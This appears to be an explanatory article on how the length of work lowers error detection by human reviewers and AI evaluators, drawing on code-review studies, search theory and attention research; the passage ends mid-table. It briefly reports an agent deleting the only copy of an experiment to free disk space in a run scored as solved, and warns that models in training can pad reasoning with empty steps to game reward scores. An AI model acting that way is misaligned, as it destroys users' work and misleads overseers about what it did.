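# Output Length and the Quality of Oversight by People and AI Models

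## What it means for oversight to get worse with length

Oversight means that a person or an AI model checks a piece of work for errors before other people rely on it. In code review, for example, a software engineer proposes a change to a program, and a colleague checks it and reports any errors before it goes into use. Suppose the colleague gets a change of 100 lines on Monday and one of 2,000 lines on Tuesday. The longer change almost certainly contains more errors, and the colleague may well report more. But for the program's safety, it matters whether the colleague finds the same share of the errors on both days, and whether a language model would do any better.

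### Counting what a reviewer finds

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of the errors present that the reviewer finds. A false alarm is a report of an error where there is none. Found-error density is the number of errors found per unit of length, for example per 1,000 lines. Programmers usually call an error in code a defect. Some invented numbers show how the measures come apart:

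| | 100-line change | 2,000-line change, careless author | 2,000-line change, careful author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors present | 5 | 100 | 20 |
| Errors found | 4 | 30 | 16 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| Found-error density (per 1,000 lines) | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| False alarms | 1 | 10 | 4 |

In the careless author's long change, the reviewer finds more than seven times as many errors as in the short change but misses 70 of 100. In the careful author's long change, the reviewer does exactly as well as on the short change, but the density of found errors is a fifth as high because the change has fewer errors for its length. Ranking the three reviews by density alone would put this one last.

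Published figures often give the number of errors found but not the number present. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* announces a tool that has a team of Claude agents review each proposed code change. The tool reported an average of 7.5 issues in changes of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 in changes of under 50 lines. It therefore found more issues in large changes but fewer per line, with under 7.5 per 1,000 lines in large changes and over 10 per 1,000 in small ones. Without a count of the errors present, we can't tell whether the tool misses a larger share of the errors in large changes or large changes contain fewer errors per line. The tool also assigns more agents to larger changes, so review effort rose with length.

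A detection rate means little without a measure of false alarms, because a reviewer who flags every line catches every error. Researchers therefore also report precision, the share of a reviewer's reports that are correct (80%, 75% and 80% in the table). They often combine precision P and recall R (the detection rate) into one number, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are high. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to judge the runs of AI agents, systems that work through a task on their own over many steps. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failed runs, but about two in five of its flags were on runs that had not failed. Claude Opus 4.6 had slightly better precision but flagged only 32% of the failed runs.

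Some of that difference may lie in how readily a reviewer speaks up. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an AI code reviewer at OpenAI that should report a suspected bug only when the expected benefit outweighs the expected cost. They write the net value of a report as

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm.

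Suppose a true report saves ten hours, checking any report takes half an hour, and a false alarm wastes another hour. Reporting an error then saves time on average if the reviewer is at least about 14% sure the error is real. If a false alarm wastes another five hours instead of one, the threshold rises to about 37%. A reviewer who requires more certainty before reporting errors in long work, perhaps to keep the list of complaints readable, will have a lower detection rate there even if they notice errors just as well.

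### Four variables that studies mix up

Tuesday's change differs from Monday's in more than length. The colleague probably reads it faster and has handled more material by the end of the day. Some of its errors are around line 1,900, and the short change ends before that point.

Length here means the amount of material a reviewer judges in one item. To isolate its effect, a study has to keep the kind, difficulty and number of errors per line the same, allow reading time in proportion to length, and hold constant the reviewer's other work and the errors' positions. Dividing the same text into pieces of different lengths meets most of these conditions. Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, had Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 and GPT-4o judge the same translations as short segments, as whole documents and as random groups of five documents. The inputs averaged 103,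 507 and 2,713 tokens, the units in which language models read and write text, each a little shorter than an English word on average. The models reported fewer errors in the longer inputs, and differences between texts cannot explain this because the sentences were the same. Position is harder to rule out as an explanation, because joining documents also moves most of the errors further from the start.

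The effect of length is harder to isolate when some kinds of tasks naturally produce longer work than others. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues collected, agents took an average of 10 steps in science tasks and 28 in software tasks, so a judge that does worse on long runs may just be worse at judging software tasks. The researchers had to compare long and short runs within each field to separate the effect of length from that of field.

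Review rate is the amount of material read per hour. A reviewer who has one hour for each code change reads a 100-line change at 100 lines an hour and a 2,000-line change at 2,000, so any drop in detection on the longer change could come from haste rather than length. A study of review rate should keep the text and its errors fixed and change only the time limit. Records of everyday work, such as a much-cited study of code review at Cisco Systems, are harder to interpret because reviewers mostly set their own pace. For an AI model, the closest equivalent to reading time is the amount of computation it may use. Trębacz and colleagues varied that amount for a reviewer built on GPT-5.1-Codex, using a fixed set of known issues. The reviewer found a large share of the serious issues even with little computation, and more computation mostly reduced false alarms.

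Reviewer load is the total work a reviewer handles in a session, a day or a week, whatever the length of each item. Twenty changes of 100 lines make the same load as one of 2,000. To isolate the effect of load, a study would keep the items and the pace alike and vary how many items the reviewer has already done, preferably in random order so that hard items do not pile up late in the day. Load is probably what programmers feel most at present. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Half said that the number of changes per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A vendor of AI code review paid for the survey, which measured opinion and did not count missed errors. An AI evaluator has no load in this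 sense if it starts afresh on each item, but it can if someone gives it many items in one conversation.

The last factor is the position of the error. A reviewer might check the opening pages closely and skim the rest, or lose the thread in the middle. A study can isolate this effect by placing the same error at different points in a text of fixed length. Position and length are easy to confuse because a longer text has more middle and more end. If reviewers tend to miss errors past line 500, average detection falls as texts get longer, even if length itself has no effect. A person who reads straight through also reaches later errors after more time on the task, so a careful study would vary the reading order too.

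### How an AI evaluator works

An AI evaluator is a language model that finds errors in a piece of work, or scores or ranks it. It receives its instructions, the work and any background material as one sequence of tokens, then writes its answer token by token. All of this has to fit in the context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* describes as a model's working memory. The window of Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, holds a million tokens, and the model can write up to 128,000 in a single answer, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*. A long novel fits easily, but fitting in the window does not guarantee a careful reading. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows. This warning is general, and tests are needed to show how far it applies to finding errors.

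Evaluators differ mainly in what they return. A critic model reads a whole output and returns a written list of its errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic built from a model in the GPT-4 family. It takes a question and an answer and attaches comments to quoted passages of the answer. Its detection rate is easy to measure, because people can check whether a critique names a bug they already know about. The length of the critique matters as well as the length of the work, because critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the bug but also more likely to include invented bugs.

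A reward model returns a score or a ranking, usually so that developers can train another model with it. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) writes it as a function R(x, y) = r, which turns a prompt x and a response y into a single number r. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes the formats of two kinds of reward model for mathematics problems. The ordinary kind, an outcome reward model, takes a problem and a solution and returns yes or no on whether the final answer is correct. A process reward model returns a separate verdict on each step of the reasoning, v₁ to vₙ, and then one on the whole solution. Step verdicts show where the error is, but *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that training on them requires a correctness label for every intermediate step, which makes them far more costly.

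These formats limit what a test of length can measure. A single score for a 200-step run doesn't list errors, so researchers can't compute a detection rate from it. They can only check whether the score falls when the work contains an error, or whether the evaluator ranks the better of two works higher. The ranking can be right even if the evaluator missed every error in both works. Process reward models allow a more detailed test, often of whether the evaluator identifies the earliest wrong step, but this test gives no credit for finding later errors.

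The length of the work under judgment also differs from the length of the background material supplied with it. A reviewer of a 100-line change may need thousands of lines of surrounding program to see what the change will break, but the judged length is still 100 lines, however much the reviewer reads. Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the whole code repository and the ability to run code, and it caught more critical issues with fewer false alarms than when it had only the change. More background can therefore help, although their comparison does not separate the effect of repository access from that of running code, and a model with such tools can open the files it needs instead of taking in everything at once. Domhan and Zhu separated the two lengths by supplying a whole document and its translation and asking for errors in one sentence at a time. If a study reports only "input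 length", readers cannot tell which of the two lengths it varied.

### Why the question matters for AI

Developers train current models partly on judgments of their outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. An error that raters overlook earns the same reward as correct work. If raters overlook more errors in long answers, training will be weakest at correcting errors in those answers. Raters already miss many errors in short answers. When CriticGPT flagged problems in ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, reviewers who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters lowered the ratings of "flawless"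 answers that much only 6% of the time.

Length can also distort automated scoring. The survey of process reward models warns that a model in training can raise its score by adding wordy, empty steps to its reasoning.

After training, the volume of output makes supervision difficult. Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 trajectories, which are full records of an agent's thoughts, its actions and the results of those actions. Some were 200 steps long. In one run that counted as solved, the agent had deleted the only copy of a long experiment to free disk space, and only someone who read the steps would have known. The most extreme case so far may be the software rewrite that Jarred Sumner describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to produce a change of over a million lines in 11 days. At 500 lines an hour, a person would need 2,000 hours to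 read it, about a year of full-time work. Sumner relied instead on a test suite with about a million checks, and had at least two other instances of Claude review each piece in context windows separate from the one used to write it.

The acceptable balance between missed mistakes and false alarms also differs between training and supervision. Trębacz and colleagues let the checks they use in training be over-sensitive, because catching mistakes matters more there than avoiding false alarms. In the reviewer they give to engineers, they accept a somewhat lower detection rate, because people stop using a tool that keeps raising false alarms.

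### What different kinds of study can show

Planted-error experiments give the strongest evidence, because researchers know how many errors there are and can set the length. Their weakness is that planted errors can differ from real ones. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to hide bugs in code and asked them to confirm that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The resulting bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot than those that raters had found in ordinary answers. The code was also short, so CriticGPT's good results are little evidence of how it would perform on long work.

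Other researchers collect errors that arose naturally and have people mark them. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) tests evaluators this way on the long written reasoning of AI models. The measured detection rate is only as accurate as the marking. If people miss more errors in long texts, the marking will be least complete there. An evaluator that misses the same errors will then look better than it is, and one that finds them will have those correct detections counted as false alarms.

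Records of code review in the workplace often cover large numbers of reviewers working under real deadlines, and they mostly provide the number of errors found per line of code. Medical screening and chart audits provide more evidence about the effects of workload, because each reader checks many similar items in a row and a second reading or later diagnosis can reveal some of what the reader missed.

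Some studies split long work into shorter pieces to test whether this helps reviewers catch errors. The results also give some evidence about the cause. If reviewers catch more errors in shorter pieces with the same total reading time, length was probably part of the problem. The simplest method is chunking, which cuts the work into consecutive pieces for separate review. Decomposition is the broader term for dividing a review into smaller questions, for instance by claim, step or type of error. Either can cause reviewers to miss cross-chunk errors, which show only when someone compares distant parts. For example, if one reviewer gets page 2 and another gets page 90, both can review their pages perfectly and still miss a contradiction between the two.

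## What arithmetic and theories of attention predict

Long work is more likely than short work to still contain an error after review, partly because it has more errors to miss. This effect doesn't depend on attention, so it would occur even if the reviewer never tired or hurried and found exactly 80% of the errors in work of any length.

### A constant detection rate

Take a piece of work with n units, such as lines of code or factual claims. Each unit contains an error with probability e, and the reviewer finds each error with probability p. The chance that a given unit contains an error that the reviewer misses is then e(1 − p). If the units are independent, the chance that the reviewer misses nothing in the whole work is

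(1 − e(1 − p))ⁿ.

If 2% of units contain an error (e = 0.02) and the reviewer catches 80% of errors (p = 0.8), then 0.4% of units contain a missed error. The reviewer gets through 100 units without a miss about 67% of the time, and through 1,000 units about 2% of the time. The average number of missed errors rises from 0.4 to 4. To get back to 67% on 1,000 units, the reviewer would have to catch 98% of errors, or the author would have to make a tenth as many errors.

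So if a manager sees more bugs escape from large changes, the reviewers may still be just as good on large changes as on small ones. The formula overstates the problem if errors cluster, as when an author misunderstands one function and repeats the mistake each time they use it. Missed errors are then concentrated in a few documents, and more of the others have none.

### A fixed hour

Reviewers rarely get ten times as long to check ten times the material. Search theory, a branch of operations research that began with the US Navy's hunt for submarines in the Second World War, offers a simple model of searching with limited time. *Search Theory* (Morse, 1974) starts with g, the small chance of spotting the target in one glance in a random direction. The chance of missing it in all of j glances is (1 − g)ʲ, so the chance of finding it is 1 − (1 − g)ʲ, or very nearly 1 − exp(−jg). The mathematician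 B. O. Koopman called this the law of random search in 1946, according to *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory*, a report on search and rescue.

Morse gives the example of a person looking for one book in a bookcase of N books. The chance of finding it within t minutes is about 1 − exp(−ρt/N), where ρ is the person's effective search rate. For books in random order, this rate is 100 to 200 books a minute, including time spent checking wrong books. At 150 books a minute, a person who searches for two minutes has a 63% chance of finding the book among 300 books and a 22% chance among 1,200.

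For code, replace books with lines, write r for the review rate in lines per hour and k for the reviewer's effective search rate. The detection rate is then

p = 1 − exp(−k/r).

The table assumes k = 400 (a figure invented for convenience), 20 errors per 1,000 lines, and one hour of review per change.

| Lines in the change | Errors present | Detection rate | Errors found | Found-error density (per 1,000 lines) |
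|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 0.86 | 3.5 | 17 |
| 400 | 8 | 0.63 | 5.1 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.33 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 0.18 | 7.3 | 3.6 |

This reviewer never gets tired, but the number of errors found per line still falls by almost four-fifths between the smallest change and the largest, because the total found approaches a ceiling of eight per hour while the number of lines keeps growing. If a company gave every review one hour, a chart of errors found per line against change size would slope steeply downwards, and people could easily blame fatigue.

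Even reviewers who search in an orderly way would find a smaller share of errors once the output is too long to cover in the time they have. Morse also considers an orderly searcher who covers every spot once and never misses what they look at. After enough looking to cover the whole area once, this searcher has a 100% chance of success, compared with 63% for a random searcher. Given one hour, an orderly reviewer who covers 400 lines an hour would find every error in a change of up to 400 lines, but only 40% of the errors in a 1,000-line change. Results for partly orderly searches fall between those for orderly and random ones.

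The formula includes the review rate but not the length. A reviewer who has five hours for 1,000 lines has a detection rate of 0.86. If the same 1,000 lines are split into five pieces with 12 minutes for each, the detection rate stays at 0.33, because the reviewer still covers 1,000 lines an hour.

Someone who reads a file from top to bottom can still miss things, much as someone glancing around a bookcase can, because moving one's eyes over a line is not the same as taking it in. *Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022) reviews evidence on why people overlook things in plain view, such as typos in their own papers. The eyes fix on about four places a second, and each time a person can identify only some of what is in range. In laboratory searches for a letter T among Ls, people typically miss 5–10% of the Ts even though the display stays up until they answer. Wolfe and colleagues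 propose that people have two internal timers. One makes a person give up on a single item they can't quickly identify, and the other ends the whole search. If a reviewer's sense of when to stop comes from reviews of ordinary length, they will probably stop too soon on a very long one.

The exponential formula also assumes that each look at an error is an independent chance to find it. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, tested this assumption by showing people each display twice. If misses are random, the share of targets that a person misses both times should equal the product of the two miss rates. If the person always misses certain targets, the share should be higher. With clear white letters on grey, the share matched the product almost exactly, but with faint letters on a noisy background it was higher. A subtle bug is probably more like a faint letter. If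 a particular reviewer can't find a fifth of the errors, the detection rate at 200 lines an hour is 0.69 instead of 0.86, and extra time can't raise it above 0.8.

### Tiredness and boredom

Detection can also get worse even when the pace stays the same. During the Second World War, Norman Mackworth observed that radar operators detected fewer signals the longer they had been on watch, as *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* recounts. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement and still disagree about its cause some eighty years later.

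Overload theories hold that keeping watch is hard work, which drains a limited pool of mental resources faster than it can refill. Underload theories hold that the work is so dull that attention drifts. Some experiments support the overload view, because performance declined more steeply on harder tasks. For example, *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes studies in which accuracy fell further over time when people also had to hold locations in memory. Older underload theories, which attributed the decline to low arousal, had trouble explaining why people find monotonous tasks tiring and stressful. Theories of mind wandering avoid this difficulty, according to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*.

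Resource theories predict that a code reviewer's detection of defects will fall fastest in dense, unfamiliar code, while boredom theories predict that it will fall fastest in long stretches of routine code with no defects. In both, the decline depends on time spent working, so a reviewer who has spent two hours on twenty small changes should do about as badly as one who has spent two hours on a single large change, and a break should help both reviewers.

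It is uncertain how much of this applies to documents. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in the classic experiments were brief, whereas a medical image stays in view until the radiologist moves on. A page of code or text also stays in view, so a reader whose mind wanders can go back over it, unlike a radar operator, who may miss a signal entirely after two seconds of inattention.

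### Rare errors

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied how often a visual search contained a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half the displays had one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

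Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer stayed rare, at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in one session of about three hours and missed 12% of the cancers. The comparison isn't clean, because the radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment. Still, if tiredness alone caused the misses, they should have missed more cancers in the long session than in their ordinary work, but they missed fewer.

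One explanation is that people demand more evidence before they report something rare. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, how well a person can tell targets from everything else, from the criterion, how much evidence they need before saying yes. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people's criterion much stricter, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, and had no reliable effect on their sensitivity. The average is probably too high, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts. The shift was larger in experiments in which people learned after every display whether they had been right. Code reviewers seldom get such prompt feedback, so their criterion may shift less than the laboratory results suggest.

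Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a different explanation, which links rarity to boredom. Sixty people each searched 1,420 displays for a T, with a target in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the displays, the experimenters asked whether the person had just been thinking about the search or something else. In several analyses, people's minds wandered more when targets were rare, and once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, rarity explained little of the difference in misses. They don't conclude that mind wandering is the full explanation, partly because the models that left out rarity were usually only slightly better than those that included it.

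False alarms can help show whether a rise in misses comes from a stricter criterion or a wandering mind. A stricter criterion should reduce false alarms, while a wandering mind should increase them. Dewis and colleagues saw both misses and false alarms increase, as a wandering mind would predict. A study of long documents that reports only misses can't distinguish the two explanations.

Some of the effect may not matter for documents. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) presents evidence that many misses are hasty responses that people can correct if they are able to change their answer. A code reviewer can usually do that until approval. But a type of error can be rare even in work that is full of errors. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a game with 78 kinds of illegal item spotted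 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who finds plenty of untidy code may overlook the one security hole.

Rarity depends on the number of errors per line, so a long change with as many errors per line as a short one should not trigger the effect. But if long changes happen to contain fewer errors per line, reviewers may miss a larger share of those errors for that reason alone. This makes records from everyday work harder to interpret, because the careful author in the earlier example might get a worse review because of that care.

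### Errors that span distant places

Cross-chunk errors test the reader's memory. Suppose a function on line 40 returns a distance in miles, and line 1,700 treats it as kilometres. Both lines look fine on their own. To notice the problem, the reviewer has to either hold line 40 in working memory, the small store of information people keep in mind during a task, or suspect a problem and look up the function.

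*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment by Baum and colleagues in which reviewers with more working memory were better at finding delocalized defects, which involve several separate places in the code. Working memory was only weakly linked to finding other defects. If length hurts because reviewers run short of working memory, errors that span separate parts of the work should become much harder to find as the work grows, while a misspelt variable name should be about as easy to find as before.

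The number of pairs of sections to compare also grows faster than the text. A document with 10 sections has 45 pairs that might contradict each other, and one with 100 sections has 4,950. Nobody checks them all, so a reviewer has to guess which pairs matter. Even if review time grows in proportion to length, each pair gets about a tenth as much attention in the longer document.

Fregnan and colleagues, who moved faulty files between first and last place in their experiment, raise the further possibility that reviewers use up their working memory on the first few files and have less left for the rest. That would make any error late in the review harder to detect, including local ones, and the effect would be hard to distinguish from tiredness.

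### What could go wrong in a language model

A language model does not get tired, but it has weaknesses of its own. As it processes each token, it looks back at the tokens before it and gives each one a score for relevance. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1,

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)),

and uses them to take a weighted average of the information stored at those tokens. This operation is what engineers call attention. Because the weights share a fixed total, more tokens mean more competition. Suppose the one relevant token, such as the word "miles" on line 40, scores 7 points higher than every other. Among 1,000 tokens it gets 52% of the weight, among 10,000 it gets 10%, and among 100,000 it gets 1%. To keep its share, its lead would have to grow by 2.3 points every time the text became ten times longer.

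This effect is called attention dilution. The numbers are invented, so they can't be used to estimate how much a real model loses. A real model computes many of these averages in parallel and across many layers, and training can teach it to give relevant tokens a larger lead. If dilution does matter, it should make errors harder to detect, wherever they are and however few there are. Background material should also make detection worse, even if nobody asked the model to review it.

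Recent tests show that models use long inputs less well. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 models with downloadable weights, all from 2025 or earlier, on questions about artificial documents. GLM 4.5 answered about 97% correctly when the documents came to 32,000 tokens and about 87% at 128,000. Qwen3 Coder 480B fell from about 90% at 32,000 tokens to 71% at 200,000. Some questions asked for facts that the documents did not contain, and at 200,000 tokens all 11 models tested made up answers to more than 10% of these. An evaluator with the same weakness would report errors that aren't there, so length could increase false alarms as well as misses. Reviewing is a different task, though, because a reviewer has to work out what to look for instead of getting it from a question.

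Roig's results don't show why the models got worse. Dilution is one possible cause, and the position of the information is another. Researchers reported in 2023 that models used facts in the middle of a long text less well than facts near either end, a problem they called "lost in the middle". Newer models may have this weakness to a lesser degree. Where it persists, the same error should be harder for a model to find in the middle of a document than near the start or end.

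The last candidate explanation is that chatbots learn to give fairly short replies, and a complete list of the errors in a long document may be much longer than that. In their study of translation scoring, Domhan and Zhu found that 99% of the replies in a large collection of chatbot conversations were under 516 tokens. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the errors in a whole document, its list averaged about 300 tokens, while its separate lists for the segments of the same documents added up to about 1,000.

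A cap on how many errors a model lists would produce the same pattern as a fixed hour of review. A model that stops after ten errors can report all the errors in a text with 10, half in a text with 20 and a quarter in a text with 40. An easy way to tell a cap from trouble with reading is to put a single error in a very long text. The model should still report the error if it only keeps its lists short, but should often miss it if the problem is dilution or position. Another test is to show the model its list and ask for more errors. New, correct reports would suggest that the model could find those errors all along. If the model ranks errors before listing them, a cap might leave out mostly minor ones and do less harm than the raw detection rate suggests.

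### Where people and models could fail alike

People and models could both run short of effort. A model performs at least as much computation on each token of a long text as on each token of a short one, so it does not skim. But many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may have a limit. Under the same limit, a 2,000-line change gets a twentieth as much reasoning per line as a 100-line change. The exponential formula might then describe a model about as well as it describes a person, with tokens of reasoning in place of minutes.

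Short lists also have a human counterpart. Radiologists who have found one abnormality tend to overlook others in the same image, a problem called satisfaction of search, and Wolfe and colleagues suggest that some proofreading failures are of this kind. People and models could both miss contradictions between distant passages, though for different reasons, since a person may have forgotten the early passage while a model still has it in its context window. Adding a model to a person's review, or a person to a model's, probably helps least with these contradictions.

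A model that starts afresh on each item doesn't get tired or bored. If a model gets many items in one conversation, dilution could look like fatigue, but a new conversation would remove the effect at once, whereas a person needs rest. A model that starts afresh also can't come to expect clean items after a run of them. Its training might have given it that expectation, in which case it would be less likely to flag problems than it should be, from the first item on.

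The position of an error could also affect people and models differently. A tired or hurried person who reads from top to bottom should miss the most errors at the end. A model that uses the middle of a long input poorly should catch more errors at the end than in the middle. The last tenth of a long document is therefore a good place to compare them.

### The price of cutting work into pieces

Chunking should help against dilution, middle-position loss and short lists, because each piece is short and gets its own answer. It can't help with haste unless the reviewer also gets more time, and it hides cross-chunk errors. It can also multiply false alarms. Suppose the review of each chunk produces a false alarm with probability f. If the chunks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among m chunks is

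1 − (1 − f)ᵐ.

With f = 0.05 and m = 20, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. If a single review of the whole document also has a 5% chance of a false alarm, chunking makes a false alarm about 13 times as likely.

How much this matters depends on how the reports are used. Twenty chunks with f = 0.05 produce one false alarm on average, and an engineer who reads the list can dismiss it. But if any report automatically blocks the work, almost two in three perfect documents will fail.

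A stricter criterion would reduce false alarms, but the reviewer would miss more errors. To bring the chance of at least one false alarm in the whole document back down to 5%, the reviewer would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.26% per chunk. Standard signal detection theory assumes that the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width with or without an error. Under that assumption, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5% would catch only about 38% at the stricter setting. More evidence on each report, for instance from running the code, would let the reviewer reduce false alarms without missing more errors.

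The formula sometimes overstates how much splitting a document increases false alarms. If false alarms occur at a steady rate per line, reviewing the whole document produces as many as reviewing its chunks separately, so splitting adds none. If one misunderstanding causes a model to object to the same harmless habit in every chunk, the false alarms are concentrated in fewer documents, although the average number per document stays the same.

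Splitting a document into smaller chunks also makes each chunk more likely to be free of errors. If a document contains five errors, at least 15 of 20 chunks will have no errors, as will at least 95 of 100 smaller ones. A person who checks these chunks is in much the same position as a radiologist who screens mostly healthy patients. Very small chunks could therefore bring back the low-prevalence effect, with fewer false alarms and more missed errors than the formula predicts.

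## Experiments that plant errors for people to find

In everyday work, nobody knows how many errors a reviewer could have found, because some defects go unnoticed in a program for years. Researchers who plant errors know how many they planted, and they can move an error without changing the rest of the work.

This control makes the experiments somewhat less realistic. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) asked developers to review three changes to jEdit, a real text editor. The changes already contained three defects, and the researchers added 19 more, for a total of 22 in about 750 lines. One participant commented, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad". None of the participants had worked on jEdit, and they couldn't ask the code's author what a line was for, as a colleague could. The researchers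 also counted only faults that make a program behave wrongly, because people disagree about what makes code hard to maintain. Finding such code is one of the main purposes of review in practice.

The number of planted errors can change the detection rate. For a master's thesis in psychology, *The Influence of Error Density on Error Detection Efficiency*, Ahr (1959) had 216 students proofread a chapter about the geography of Canada. Students whose first ten pages contained 12 typing errors caught 71% of them. Those with 60 errors in the same pages caught 86%, and those with 240 caught 79%. The rise between 12 and 60 errors resembles the low-prevalence effect. An experimenter who packs a text with errors to get more data from each participant may therefore measure a higher detection rate than people would reach on cleaner text. Comparing two conditions within one experiment is safer than using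 any single percentage to predict how people will perform in real work.

### The same defect in the first file or the last

Fregnan and colleagues ran the cleanest test of position. They wrote a code change spanning five Java files, each 44 to 63 lines long, and put one defect in each of two files. The first was a corner-case defect in a function that sets discounts. According to the comment above it, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off, but the code checked for levels above 2, so customers at level 2 got no discount. The second was a missing-break defect in a function that calculates shipping costs by country. The word "break" normally ends each country's instructions, and without it the program continues into the next set. The UK's instructions had no "break", so the program multiplied the cost by 1.27, as intended, and then doubled it.

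For 56 participants, the file with the corner-case defect came first and the file with the missing break came last. For the other 50, the researchers swapped the two files and renamed them to keep the order alphabetical, as it is on GitHub. Neither file depended on the other. About two-thirds of the participants were software developers. They did not know that the code contained planted defects, and the researchers told them only to review it as they normally would.

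| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Both combined | 60 of 106 (57%) | 42 of 106 (40%) |

When the file with the corner-case defect came first, 34 people found the defect and 22 didn't, which gives odds of 1.55. When the file came last, 18 found it and 32 didn't, so the odds were 0.56, or 64% lower. If position made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Adjusting for participants' experience, interruptions and total review time barely changes the estimate.

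Other researchers sometimes misquote this figure. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) reports that reviewers were 64% more likely to catch a bug in the first file than one in the last. This confuses odds with probabilities and applies the result for one defect to both. Participants were 69% more likely to find the corner-case defect when it came first. For the two defects combined, the figure is 43%.

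The odds of finding the missing break were also 31% lower when its file came last, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about a third of the time. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the two defects take different amounts of effort to find. To find the corner-case defect, a reviewer has to read the comment, understand the code and notice that they disagree. A missing break is a familiar pattern, and one participant who found it said they always check for it because they have made the mistake themselves.

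This explanation is plausible, but the experiment was too small to show that position affects the two defects differently. For the missing break, the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% lower odds of being found in last place to 49% higher odds, which includes the 64% drop seen for the corner case. The evidence for a position effect in general is stronger, because every participant had one defect at the front and one at the back. Of the 106 participants, 34 found only the front defect, 16 found only the back one, 26 found both and 30 found neither. If position made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 34 to 16 would occur less than 2% of the time.

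Participants may have missed more in the last file because they gave it less time. The first file was on their screens for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. According to the random-search formula, a reviewer who finds 57% of defects in 8.6 minutes should find about 45% in 6.1, and the participants found 40%. The shorter time could therefore account for most of the drop, even if people were just as alert at the end. The calculation is rough, since a file can be on screen while nobody is reading it, and participants probably spent some of their time on the first file getting to know the program. It also doesn't explain why people gave the last file less time, which could have been because they were tired, bored or keen to finish.

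Most participants didn't notice the effect of position. After the researchers showed them the defects, 73% said that position had not influenced whether they found the corner case, and 76% said the same of the missing break. Asking reviewers is therefore a poor way to find out whether they lose concentration towards the end of a long change.

The whole change was under 300 lines, which many programmers would consider a comfortable size. Fregnan and colleagues expected a stronger effect in longer changes but kept theirs short because they feared that people would abandon a longer task. Even so, only 106 of the 372 people who opened the experiment provided usable reviews. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of position from that of time on task, because the researchers did not make any participants start at the end.

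### Small changes and large ones

Baum and colleagues varied the amount of code, which Fregnan and colleagues kept fixed. Fifty developers, 46 of them professionals, reviewed one small change and then two large ones, A and B, in random order. They had no time limit.

| | Small change | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Defects | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Average review time (minutes) | 8.5 | 23.9 | 26.9 |
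| Review rate (lines per hour) | 219 | 1,233 | 520 |
| Detection rate | 59% | 35% | 35% |

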